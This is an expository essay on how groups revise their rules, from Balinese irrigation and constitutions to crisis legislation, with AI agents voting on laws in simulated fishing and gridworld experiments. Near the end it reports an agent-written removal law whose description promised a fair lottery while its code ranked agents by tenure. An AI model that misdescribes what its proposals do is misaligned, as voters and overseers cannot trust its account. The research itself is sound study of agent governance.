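Some crises result from rewriting the rules. *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change* (Ostrom and Basurto, 2011) describes rice farmers in Bali whose irrigation rules were part of their religion and enforced by priests. Officials and engineers saw the rules as superstition. When the Indonesian government demanded more rice, experts taught the farmers to grow up to three crops a year, which disrupted the traditional planting schedule. Disastrous pest outbreaks followed, and the experts had to reverse their efforts. The old rules had both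 coordinated water use and kept pests from spreading. Restoring them was the right response, though the best reason for doing so became clear only after the farmers had abandoned them.

### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions provide a long record of large rewrites. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

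Wars and other crises make countries more likely to replace their constitutions. Elkins and colleagues reason that in a crisis, a ruler has more to lose by staying within limits written for calmer times. The ruler can obey the limits anyway, amend or reinterpret them, or replace the constitution. If courts and rivals are likely to enforce the limits, the ruler has more reason to obey. If the constitution is easy to amend, a ruler who won't obey has less reason to replace it. Constitutions that were easier to amend did tend to last longer, which fits the point about amendment.

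An amendment follows the constitution's own rules for change, while a replacement does not. Replacements also usually change the content much more. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. After a year with amendments, a constitution's features had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the earlier version, where 1 would be a perfect match. After a replacement, the correlation was 0.53. A group that makes small changes too difficult may therefore end up with a much larger one.

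Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second oldest still in force, after that of the United States. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, attribute its survival largely to its flexibility. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to it, in 67 years. They gradually turned a monarchy with a limited electorate into a parliamentary democracy without needing a new constitution.

Norway's amendment procedure is easy only compared with the American one, which requires approval by two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment, voters elect another, and two thirds of the new parliament must approve it. The election in between forces politicians to wait, and in about two thirds of the years since 1814 no amendments passed. The Norwegian case therefore supports combining a moderate threshold with a delay,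 but it is weak evidence about a group of agents that could amend its rules every hour.

The comparison of constitutions may overstate how much the amendment procedure helps a constitution last, because countries whose politicians get along may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it. A constitution's survival also doesn't prove its quality. The constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in Chile in 1980 outlasted the dictatorship, although with large amendments. Replacing a constitution doesn't guarantee a change in how a country is governed, either. The Dominican Republic has adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout that time.

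### Romano and Coffee on laws passed in a crisis

In July 2002, a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted an enormous accounting fraud, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to tighten the rules for company accounts. The Senate approved it 99 to 0. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that existing research gave little support to its main requirements. One requirement stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, but most studies had found no link between such consulting and worse audits.

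Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2014) extended the argument to financial law in general. After a crisis, legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong. They pick up ready-made proposals, which may not fit the problem, and the American system then makes the resulting law very hard to repeal. Romano proposed that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress reconsiders and renews them, and that regulators be able to grant exemptions in the meantime to learn what works.

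John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a paper about the law that Congress passed in response to the banking crisis of 2008. Investors and taxpayers rarely organise because they are numerous and each has little at stake, whereas banks are few and have a great deal at stake. Coffee argued that only a scandal or a crash gives politicians enough reason to take the public's side. Afterwards the public loses interest and regulators relax. An expiry date would bring the law back for a vote just when the industry had recovered its influence, and the industry would only have to prevent renewal. He preferred an imperfect law that regulators could adjust later.

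Later events partly support both views. Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that auditors check a company's internal controls cost far more than expected. Regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007, and Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement in 2010. Congress and the regulators corrected the law even though it had no expiry date, as Coffee would expect, but only after companies had paid the higher costs for years.

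In 2018, a decade after the banking crisis, Congress weakened part of Dodd-Frank by raising the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of a bank from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also found that looser standards adopted after the 2018 law had made supervision less effective. This fits Coffee's view that the industry regains its influence. It also shows that having no expiry date only partly protects a law. Neither episode settles the dispute, because nobody knows what Congress would have done with laws that were about to expire.

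Much of the disagreement is about who can block the next vote. Suppose four of the ten agents caused a crisis by flooding the scheduler with jobs. The other six want a limit on jobs but need seven votes. During the crisis, one of the four is alarmed enough to join them, and the limit passes. If it is a standing rule, the four can't repeal it. If it expires after a month, when the alarm has faded, the four can block its renewal, which is the outcome Coffee fears.

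Now suppose the limit was a mistake, and it harms six agents more than it helps them while the other four benefit. If it is a standing rule, the six are one vote short of repealing it. If it has an expiry date, they can easily block its renewal, which is the result Romano wants. An expiry date therefore helps when the members who can block renewal are those a mistaken rule would hurt, but does harm when they are those a good rule restrains.

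### Which premises hold for AI agents

There is little direct evidence on how AI agents reform their rules after a crisis, so most of what follows is inferred from human cases and experiments on other questions.

Romano's first premise is that lawmakers have too little time to think. This premise is much weaker for agents, which can read hundreds of pages and exchange arguments in minutes. But she is also concerned about missing information, which faster thinking does not supply. A thousand agents could have debated Bali's planting calendar for a week without learning about the pests, because finding out about them required a season of planting differently. The case for reconsidering a crisis rule later therefore still holds, and the date should depend on when the rule's results will be visible.

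An AI-run institution can log every job, vote and breach, so it ought to have better information for that reconsideration than Congress does. But Kozobarich found that agents in the AI Village wrote down lessons and then failed to consult them. A designer could require that any proposal to renew a rule include the log of what happened under it, though the agents might still not weigh that evidence properly.

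Reconsideration also works less well if everyone makes the same mistake. A human legislature usually contains opponents with a reason to look for faults, although the 99 votes for Sarbanes-Oxley suggest that a scandal can silence them. Agents built on one model may overlook a fault when they adopt a rule, then overlook it again when an expiry date makes them vote on renewing it.

Coffee's argument depends on vested interests, which some agents have much more than others. Ten copies of one model that work for the same company towards the same goal may have nothing to lobby for. In Research City, principal investigators compete for credit from a single pool, which gives them a reason to defend rules that favour their own projects. Agents that represent different customers may also defend those customers' interests. Niranjani and colleagues found that self-governing groups were reluctant to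 punish, which looks a little like an industry resisting regulation but could equally be a habit from training. An operator can examine this by comparing how agents vote when a rule affects their own budgets with how the same models vote when it affects only others.

Coffee also argues that attention fades after a crisis, which probably applies less to agents than to the people who supervise them. A program can remind agents of an old crisis every month, but a manager who spent a week on that crisis in March may approve letting a safeguard lapse in September without reading why it was there.

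These points favour different defaults for different rules in an AI-run institution. A crisis rule that mainly burdens the members who vote on it can safely expire, because they will know if it is worth keeping. A rule that protects outsiders, or restrains a minority large enough to block renewal, should stay in force until somebody makes the case for removing it. It still needs a review date, since it was also written in a hurry and may be badly designed.

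## Choosing which rules to change and trying them out

A group that decides on a rewrite still has to choose which rules to change. It can't copy a list of good rules, because Ostrom found no specific rule that the lasting systems shared. Her eight design principles are the nearest thing to a guide. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong sets them out roughly as follows:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
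2. The rules fit local conditions, and members who receive more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules.
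8. In a large system, small groups run their own affairs inside larger ones.

Fit, participation, monitoring and nested layers matter most when a group amends its rules.

Rules have to fit one another, so changing one often requires changing another. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes Chhattis Mauja, a large irrigation system run by farmers in Nepal. The farmers divide the system into 177 *kulara*, a unit that originally meant a day's labour on the main canal. A branch canal with five *kulara* receives 5/177 of the water, supplies 5/177 of the labour and casts five of the 177 votes. If the farmers cut that branch's water but not its labour, its members would be working partly for other people's crops. The ten agents would make the same mistake if they halved an agent's share but still required it to audit everyone's logs.

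Participation helps partly because people who live with a rule notice its effects first. People also tend to obey rules they helped make. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* reports an experiment in which 40 groups harvested from a shared pool. Groups that voted on conservation rules and could punish offenders cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after they lost the power to punish. Groups that could punish but had no vote cooperated least, and their cooperation declined further once enforcement ended.

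AI agents may not have this motive. In the public-goods game of Niranjani and colleagues, imposed rules did better than rules chosen by vote as long as conditions stayed the same. But agents still know things about their own work that an operator doesn't. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) add in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* that software applies a rule literally even in situations its designers never imagined, so the people affected need real power to change it. They warn that a designer who wants participation only to increase compliance may settle for suggestion boxes and non-binding polls.

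Without monitoring, a group can't tell whether a new rule failed or members ignored it. Some rules are much easier to monitor than others. Ostrom points out that anyone out fishing in a closed season is almost certainly breaking the rules. A ban on weekend jobs is easier to check than a ban on wasteful jobs.

In a system with nested layers, one part can change its rules while the rest keeps working as before. For example, farmers along one channel can change their water rota without changing the rules that divide the river among the main canals. The larger units handle problems that the smaller ones can't, such as a dispute between farmers on two different canals.

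### The evidence for the principles

Michael Cox coded 33 studies that evaluated the principles. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong reports that 24 of them, or 73%, were moderately or highly supportive. Four were neutral, four moderately negative and one strongly negative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later reviewed 91 studies and again found the principles well supported.

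They also split each of the principles on boundaries, fit and monitoring in two, as Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* explains. For monitoring, one part covers watching the users and the other covers watching the resource. For example, the ten agents' scheduler could record every job correctly and still work from an outdated budget figure.

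Critics argue that Ostrom's list of principles omits conditions such as a group's size, how alike its members are, who leads them and how much they depend on the resource. Ostrom replied that these conditions help explain whether a group organises, while the principles concern why some of the resulting institutions last. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because these conditions can change after a group has organised. If a company adds 90 agents to an established group of ten, for example, the group's size becomes a problem.

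Anderies, Janssen and Schlager (2016), in *Institutions and the performance of coupled infrastructure systems*, raise a more serious difficulty. Even if each of Ostrom's eight principles is simply present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and each may work differently in different surroundings. Very few studies have systematically tested the principles on cases other than those from which Ostrom derived them. Two forests in Nepal, for example, lie in the same ecological zone and have similar users. The forest whose users make the rules has regrown considerably, while the one run by a government office is deteriorating. But the forests also differ in their penalties and in how they settle disputes, so nobody can say how much of the difference in their condition is due to users making the rules.

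Ostrom came to regret the name "design principles" because she saw the principles as patterns or hypotheses. She suggested that groups turn them into questions about their own rules, such as who the monitors are and whether they have a reason to do the job well.

### Principles in software

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six principles in formal logic and tested them on simulated agents, which were simple programs with preset habits, much less capable than language models. A hundred members drew on a pool that refilled faster in some periods than in others, and some of the 20 outsiders stole from it. The researchers ran 100 trials of each arrangement, each lasting up to 500 steps.

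At first, every member obeyed the rules. With boundaries alone, all the pools ran dry after about 140 steps. When an outside authority also chose a method for sharing out the resource, updating its choice every 50 steps, about a fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long. When the members voted on the method themselves, all 100 pools lasted to the end.

The members' advantage may have come from speed rather than participation, because they voted at every step, while the outside authority applied the same criteria only once every 50 steps. The members generally voted for a queue when the pool was more than three quarters full and for rationing when it was not. A rule that switched automatically between the two at that level might have done just as well.

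Pitt and colleagues then made half the members willing to take up to 20% too much, and let some members take the wrong amount by accident. Four fifths of the pools now ran dry before step 140 despite the voting. Expelling members for a first reported offence saved most of the pools but removed far more than half the members. Graduated penalties saved every pool and kept many more members. Allowing appeals kept even more members, although a few pools ran dry because some deliberate offenders won their appeals.

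Monitoring could exhaust the pool. Checking one member used 50 units, about as much as a member usually requested. When all members were honest, checking a tenth of them at every step emptied every pool. When half of them cheated and nobody made mistakes, the same amount of checking saved 70% of the pools, while checking 1% of members saved none. A shock that changes how honest members are may therefore require a different level of monitoring, even if the limits on use stay the same.

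Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Their results support a weaker claim, because honest groups did best without monitoring of members. Ostrom thought it unlikely that any list could be both necessary and sufficient. The simulation also left out nested layers and assumed that changing the rules took no resources.

### Seven types of rule

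The principles are too general to show which rule needs amending. For that, a group can use Ostrom's seven types of rule, each of which affects a different part of a situation. (Her 1999 article calls choice rules "authority rules".)

| Type | What it settles | Possible fault | Possible change for the ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may use the resource | Too many users | Only agents on current projects may use the budget |
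| Position | Which roles exist | Nobody checks the logs | One agent serves as auditor each week |
| Choice | What members in each role may, must or must not do | The permitted shares exceed the budget | Each agent may use 8% instead of 10% |
| Aggregation | How individual decisions combine into a result | One agent can tie up all the computers | Two agents must approve any job longer than a day |
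| Information | Who must know or disclose what | Large jobs collide | Agents announce large jobs a day ahead |
| Payoff | What actions and results cost or earn | Breaking the rule pays | An agent that exceeds its limit loses twice the excess |
| Scope | Which results are allowed | Urgent work finds the budget empty | Ordinary jobs may not take the budget below 5% |

A quota is a choice rule that can help in a shortage, but only if somebody knows how much there is to divide. Fishers rarely do, and none of the 33 organised fishing groups that Edella Schlager studied limited the quantity of fish that members could catch. All of them assigned fishing spots, and nine set a minimum size for the fish. Farmers do use quotas when they have stored water they can measure. A computing budget is also easy to measure, so a quota suits it. Fixed time slots may be better for shared resources that are harder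 to measure, such as the attention of the engineers who review the agents' work.

Boundary rules, which decide who may use a resource, can give people rights to more than the resource can supply. In a study of 43 irrigation systems, fewer than 40% of those that relied on land ownership alone to decide who got water performed well, compared with over 90% of the others. Ostrom attributes this to planners exaggerating the area a system could serve, partly to justify the cost of building it. Farmers who couldn't count on getting water then saw little reason to obey the rules or maintain the canals. An operator that gives every new agent a right to draw on the same budget may produce the same result.

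### Why every rule change is an experiment

If a group considered only five options for each of the seven types of rule, it would have 5⁷ = 78,125 sets of rules to compare. (Ostrom's article misprints this as 75,525.) Communities have many more options. Ostrom and her colleagues identified 27 boundary rules in use, along with eight formulas for allocating a resource and 14 grounds for applying them, which could be combined into 112 choice rules. With five options for each of the other five types, there would be 9.45 million sets. The results would also depend on the place and its people, so Ostrom treats every change of rules as an experiment that may fail.

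A single authority tends to try a new rule on everyone at once, so a rule with a 30% chance of doing serious harm has a 30% chance of seriously harming everyone. If five separate units each try a different rule with the same risk, one or two of the rules will probably fail, but the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The units whose rules failed can then copy one that worked.

This calculation assumes the failures are independent, which is doubtful if all five groups run on one model and choose their own rules. An operator should therefore give the groups different rules to try and keep at least one group under the old rules for comparison.

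The units also need separate resources. Two groups that fish the same lake can't test two catch limits side by side, because each group's results depend on what the other takes. Rehm's five agents have only one lake, so they would have to test limits one after another or use a simulated copy.

### The lowest level and the fewest rules

If a group changes three rules at once and its results improve, it won't know which change helped. Testing every combination of three changes takes 2³ = 8 trials, whereas testing one change takes two. Ostrom adds that members can more easily understand and evaluate a few new rules, and that a group learns little from one experiment if it starts the next too soon. So the group should change the fewest rules that would correct the fault it has diagnosed.

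A rule and its enforcement count as one change for this purpose. A lower limit on jobs is useless unless something checks it and applies the penalty. Niranjani and colleagues' self-governing groups failed to notice this.

The group should also start at the lowest level, because operational rules are usually the easiest to change and to change back. *Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes a simulation of what can go wrong when higher-level rules are open to change. Its agents belonged to two rival types and could amend the rule on who counted as a citizen. When the types were equal in number, each won about half the time. But because the membership rule could be amended, a type with 51% of the agents won 90% of the time under one quorum and 95% under a higher one.

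If the diagnosis traces the problem to a higher-level rule, that is the right rule to change. For example, if four of the ten agents are causing the shortage and can block every limit on themselves, redrafting the limit will not help.

### Who bears a shortage

Many disputes over rules are about how to divide what remains. At a capacity of 56, for example, Rehm's lake can sustain a catch of 28 fish a round, 7 fewer than the five agents need. Equal shares would give each agent 5.6 fish, and each would draw 1.4 from its savings. A rota would give four agents 7 fish each and the fifth none, and a different agent would go without each round. Under either rule, the group's savings would fall by 7 fish a round.

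The table shows what happens if each agent starts with 10 saved fish.

| Allocation | Savings used each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.4 by each agent | All five run short in round 8 |
| Rota | 7 by one agent | One drops out in round 6, and the catch then feeds the other four |
| Equal shares for seven rounds, then 7 fish each for four agents | 1.4 by each agent, then none by the four | One drops out in round 8, and the catch then feeds the other four |

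The agents have 50 saved fish, which can cover a shortage of 7 fish a round for only seven rounds. No allocation of 28 fish can keep all five alive through the eighth. Rehm's checking program would raise the shares at that point, but the extra fish would come out of the stock. An allocation rule can't remove the shortage, but it decides who bears it and when. This matters a great deal, because with equal shares and no plan for round 8, all five would die. The agents should settle how to choose the one that goes without, perhaps by lot, while none of them knows who it will be.

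Members may also disagree about what makes a share fair. Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth developed a method for this, which Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, explain. It draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list of seven kinds of claim, including equality, need, contribution and effort. Each claim ranks the agents and awards them points. An agent's total is

$$B(a) = \sum_i w_i B_i(a),$$

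where $B_i(a)$ is the number of points that agent *a* receives under claim *i*, and $w_i$ is the weight of that claim. The agents then queue in order of their totals, and each receives its full request until the resource runs out. In the following example, three claims have equal weight.

| Claim | Points for agent 1 | Points for agent 2 | Points for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3 | 1 | 2 |
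| Need | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Effort | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

Agent 3 goes first. After the round, each agent votes by ranking the claims by how well they served it. Agent 1 ranks contribution first, agent 2 ranks need first, and agent 3 ranks effort first. When their lower preferences are also counted, effort receives 6.5 points, need 6 and contribution 5.5. Claims that score above the average of 6 gain weight for the next round, and those below it lose weight, so effort will count for more and contribution for less.

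In simulations, this was the only one of four methods that produced a lasting system and benefited the agents that obeyed the rules. The others were fixed weights, rationing and random allocation. Individual rounds were rather unequal, but the inequalities largely cancelled out over time. This balancing only helps members who can survive a bad round. At the lake, an agent with fewer than 7 saved fish would drop out the first time it received nothing, so later rounds could not compensate it. The group would need to guarantee each agent enough to survive the round before using the competing claims to divide the rest.

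### Searching for rules in simulation

AI agents have a great advantage over villagers here because an operator can test rules on simulated groups before any real group has to follow them. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) automated the search for rules. They used a gridworld like that of Niranjani and colleagues, with the same overseer and the same score for productivity, survival and conflict.

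The search started from rules that favoured sabotage and hoarding. A language model received the results for each set of rules and proposed a revision, which the researchers tested in two simulations. They kept three populations of rule sets, and every five rounds the best fifth of each moved to the next population. The table compares the rules that the best search had produced after 30 rounds with three other sets. Each figure is an average of ten simulations.

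| Rules | Score | Productivity | Survival | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 26% | 0% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0.9% |

The best set of rules found by the search scored 0.577, close to the maximum of 0.6. Its most important rule was to deposit any needed material at once. Agents under the general principles often announced that they were carrying wood when they could have delivered it.

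The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. The published prompt described the game but not the scoring formula, while the search received the score after every attempt. The prompt also wrongly stated that agents could carry only one item at a time, when the simulation set no limit.

The result also depends on what the score measured. The overseer removed four of the six agents whatever they did, so survival could not exceed a third. Neither the general principles nor the evolved rules led to any conflict. The two sets' scores therefore differed only in productivity, which counts deposits, and the search found a rule about depositing. The evolved rules beat the general principles under all 27 weightings of the score that Kumar and colleagues tried, but no weighting that gave productivity any value could have reversed that order. A different measure, such as one that rewarded agents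 for warning each other of danger, might have reversed it.

The study provides some evidence for parallel units. Three searches with a single population reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. The worst search got stuck on rules under which agents talked constantly. But five searches are too few to be conclusive, and according to the published procedure, the three-population searches also tested three times as many rule sets per round.

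Simulation can easily eliminate rules that merely sound good. One set of rules, called "Altruistic Helper", scored only 0.22 because agents kept giving materials to each other instead of depositing them. Another, "Aggressive Defender", led to all-out conflict and scored 0.05.

A search took about 180 simulations and cost $50 to $100. At that price, an operator could simulate each of Ostrom's 78,125 combinations twice for roughly $43,000 to $87,000, so the number of combinations is less of an obstacle for AI agents than for a village. The greater risk is that the simulation leaves out something that matters in practice. A rule that does well in simulation still needs a live trial, because the simulation may have missed, for example, a change in incentives like the one that made the optimised rules fail in the public-goods game.

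### A live trial

Suppose a company has four groups of ten agents, each with its own computers, and short jobs wait too long behind long ones. A trial rule might read: "From 1 to 28 March, group B may run jobs longer than six hours only at night. All other rules stay in force. The trial succeeds if group B completes at least 15% more tasks than the average of the other groups, and every agent in it completes at least 80% of its usual number. The trial ends at once if any agent completes no tasks for three days. The old rule returns on 29 March."

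Only one group bears the risk, and the other three show what would have happened without the change. The company should choose the trial group at random, because a group that volunteers may be one the rule suits unusually well. It should also check that group B isn't doing better at the others' expense, for instance by passing its long jobs to them.

The company has to set the thresholds before the trial, or supporters and opponents will each pick the measure that favours them afterwards. The thresholds must also allow for luck. Suppose each group's weekly output typically varies by 10% around its average, independently of the other groups and of earlier weeks. The typical chance difference between group B and the average of the other three over four weeks is then

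$$10\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A difference of 15% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial could easily miss a real improvement of 5%, because it would have to run for about 21 weeks before an improvement that small was twice the difference chance typically produces. If the company needs an answer within a month, it should test only changes it expects to have a large effect.

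Agents can also influence the result, since they have a reason to work harder during the trial if they like the new rule and to slow down if they dislike it. Because every agent must reach 80% of its usual output, one unhappy agent can make the trial fail, so the company should check the logs before it accepts such a failure as genuine.

The expiry date is useful only if the group can return to the old rule. Before the trial, the company should switch a copy of the group to the new rule and back. This may reveal practical problems, such as what to do with a long job still running when the old rule returns. Saving the old rule's text is not enough if the scheduler's settings, the agents' unused shares or the monitoring have changed in the meantime.

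Some effects have no way back, so a trial should exclude expulsions and other permanent losses, or guarantee in advance to make them good.

If the trial succeeds, the company can extend the rule to one more group at a time and keep the condition for stopping early during the first few months. A permanent rule should also be reversible, but reversing it gets harder over time. Agents begin to plan around the night queue, and somebody may delete the software that enforced the old rule. The company can repeat the test on a copy every few months to check that it can still go back. Once the copy can no longer return to the old rule, repealing the new one would be another rewrite, with its own drawbacks and need for a trial.

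## Putting the change to a vote, and how AI agents vote

A rule that has passed its trial still needs enough votes to become permanent, and in an emergency a group may have to vote without a trial. The designer decides beforehand how many votes a change requires. The agents judge the change from the information on the ballot, and experiments suggest that they may accept or reject much the same law depending on how the ballot presents it.

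### How large a majority

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the size of the required majority as a trade-off between the harm members expect from decisions made against their will and the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* explains that the expected harm falls as the share of members who must agree rises, and disappears when everyone must consent. The time and bargaining, covered in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, rise steeply near unanimity because each member can then hold out for a better deal. The best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

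The table illustrates this with invented figures for a group of ten. The agents face the same potential harm as the people but need a quarter of the effort to reach agreement.

| Votes needed | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of agreement, people | Total, people | Cost of agreement, agents | Total, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 17 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
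| 9 | 1 | 18 | 19 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

People should require eight votes here and agents should require nine. A rule that can do more harm also justifies a larger majority. If the harm were four times as great, as it might be for a rule on expelling members, people should require nine votes too. After a shock, however, keeping the old rule also does harm, and requiring a large majority makes that rule harder to replace. This is a reason to let a group adopt temporary limits with fewer votes than it needs to expel someone.

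*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to change them. In the paper's model, a constitution has one voting rule for ordinary business and possibly another for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if the group, voting under its own rules, would not change it.

Suppose ten agents need six votes for every decision, including changes to the voting rule. After a bad month, six of them fear being outvoted and want ordinary decisions to need eight votes. They have enough votes to make that change, so the old rule does not survive. It would have survived if changing it had required eight votes. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has some self-stable constitution, meaning one that would survive a vote under its own rules, but that many groups have none if the same voting rule must cover both ordinary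 decisions and changes to the rule. So a designer should normally set a separate threshold for changing the voting rule. Self-stability does not make a rule good, since the eight-vote requirement would protect a bad rule equally well.

### Five agents that vote on their own laws

After every round of fishing at Rehm's lake, each agent may propose one law, written as a program. The checking program first runs the law on a copy of the lake. If the law breaks a rule of the game, its author sees the error and has two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law changed in the dry run, such as removing Kate from the game. A law that passes runs every round from then on.

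Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small 4 and Large 3, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash. In each game, one model played all five agents. Each model played five games under each arrangement, so every row of the table below covers 40 games. The lake's capacity either stayed at 100 or fell to 65 or 56.

The main outcome is the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Expelled agents do not count as starved, so a group that expels four members and keeps one alive is a complete success on this measure. The last column shows a different pattern.

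| Lake and arrangement | Lasted 12 rounds, nobody starved | Average number alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity 100, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Capacity 100, majority vote | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Capacity falls to 65, no laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Capacity falls to 65, majority vote | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Capacity falls to 56, no laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| Capacity falls to 56, majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| The same, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
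| The same, with a starting reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| The same, with a single ruler | 15.0% | 0.47 |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Rehm matched each game with laws to one without, and the game with laws went better in 12 pairs and worse in 3. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3.5% of the time, but the figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six such comparisons made. The effect also varied by model. Haiku 4.5 never succeeded without laws and succeeded in four games out of five with them, while Mistral Small 4 went from three successes to one.

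In the scarcest lake, majority voting produced one success in 40 games. Rehm then changed one feature at a time. Extended reasoning, which lets a model think at length before it proposes or votes, raised successes to eleven. All eleven groups succeeded by removing members. In the 15 games with extended reasoning where anyone survived, about two agents on average were alive at the end, although a full lake of 56 can feed four.

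A reserve of 100 fish also produced eleven successes, and in ten of them all five agents survived. The lake falls 7 fish short each round at a capacity of 56, so the reserve could have covered the shortage for the whole game. But the agents had to pass a law to hand out the fish, and most groups didn't use the reserve well enough. All the successes came from Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no laws in its five games.

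In the single-ruler arrangement, one agent could enact any law that the checking program accepted. This did better than majority voting, but with only six successes, the difference could be due to chance. The rulers enacted fewer laws per game than the majorities did, and less than a third as many as the groups with extended reasoning. We therefore can't tell whether concentrated power failed or the rulers used it too little.

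### The laws that failed at the vote

Under majority voting, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals across the three lakes and passed about a quarter of them. The table leaves out a few miscellaneous laws.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for members in need | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
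| Removal that the dry run did not trigger | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents proposed laws to remove members quite often, but then voted them down. Nearly all of these laws named nobody in the code. A law might expel whoever had caught the least, for instance, and the dry run then showed who that was. In the scarcest lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the dry run named only other members, and 19% when it named the author.

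Self-interest does not explain all the rejections. In the scarcest lake under ordinary majority voting, 118 proposals specified which members would be removed. Agents who would have been removed voted in favour 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed only 18%. Of these proposals, 91 would have removed at least two members, and only one of those passed.

That law, written by a Sonnet 4.5 agent, removed four of the five members, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from members it removed. The remaining agent survived to the end, which was the only success in 40 games. The law's description promised a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had presumably been there from the start, so the order of the program's list would have decided who stayed. The checking program missed the mismatch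 between the law and its description because it tested only whether the law broke the rules of the game.

### The same removal, now or later

Removal laws passed more often when the preview named nobody, but those laws may have differed in other ways. Rehm therefore took a real law from one game and edited it. If the fish stock fell to a certain level, the law cut every catch to the minimum and removed any agent that still could not meet its needs. One version set the level high enough to remove an agent at once, so the preview named that agent. Another would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10 fish, so the preview showed no effects.

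All eight models voted on these laws, casting about 2,400 ballots. They approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7% of the time. Matched laws that helped the same agent won 60.1% and 63.0% approval, respectively. Approval was therefore about 52 percentage points lower for removing the agent than for helping it when the law took effect at once, but only 8 points lower when it was deferred.

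A second round of ballots separated the timing from the name:

| | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing mattered more. Naming the agent to be removed mainly changed that agent's own vote. When removal was deferred, naming the agent reduced support from 53.8% to 15.3% among agents voting on their own removal, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% among agents voting on another agent's removal.

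Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the voters saw the full source code instead of the summary, they became more cautious about everything, but they still approved 35.4% of deferred removals and only 4.2% of immediate ones. On the deferred ballots, two thirds of the voters who saw the summary and 80% of those who saw the code mentioned the removal in their written reasons.

A deferred removal may never happen, which is a sensible reason to object to it less. Over all of Rehm's games, groups passed 66 removal laws whose previews named nobody, and the group later lost a member that way in only 24 cases. But this can't be the whole explanation, because voters objected least to the deferred removal in the scarcest lake, where the stock was most likely to reach 10.

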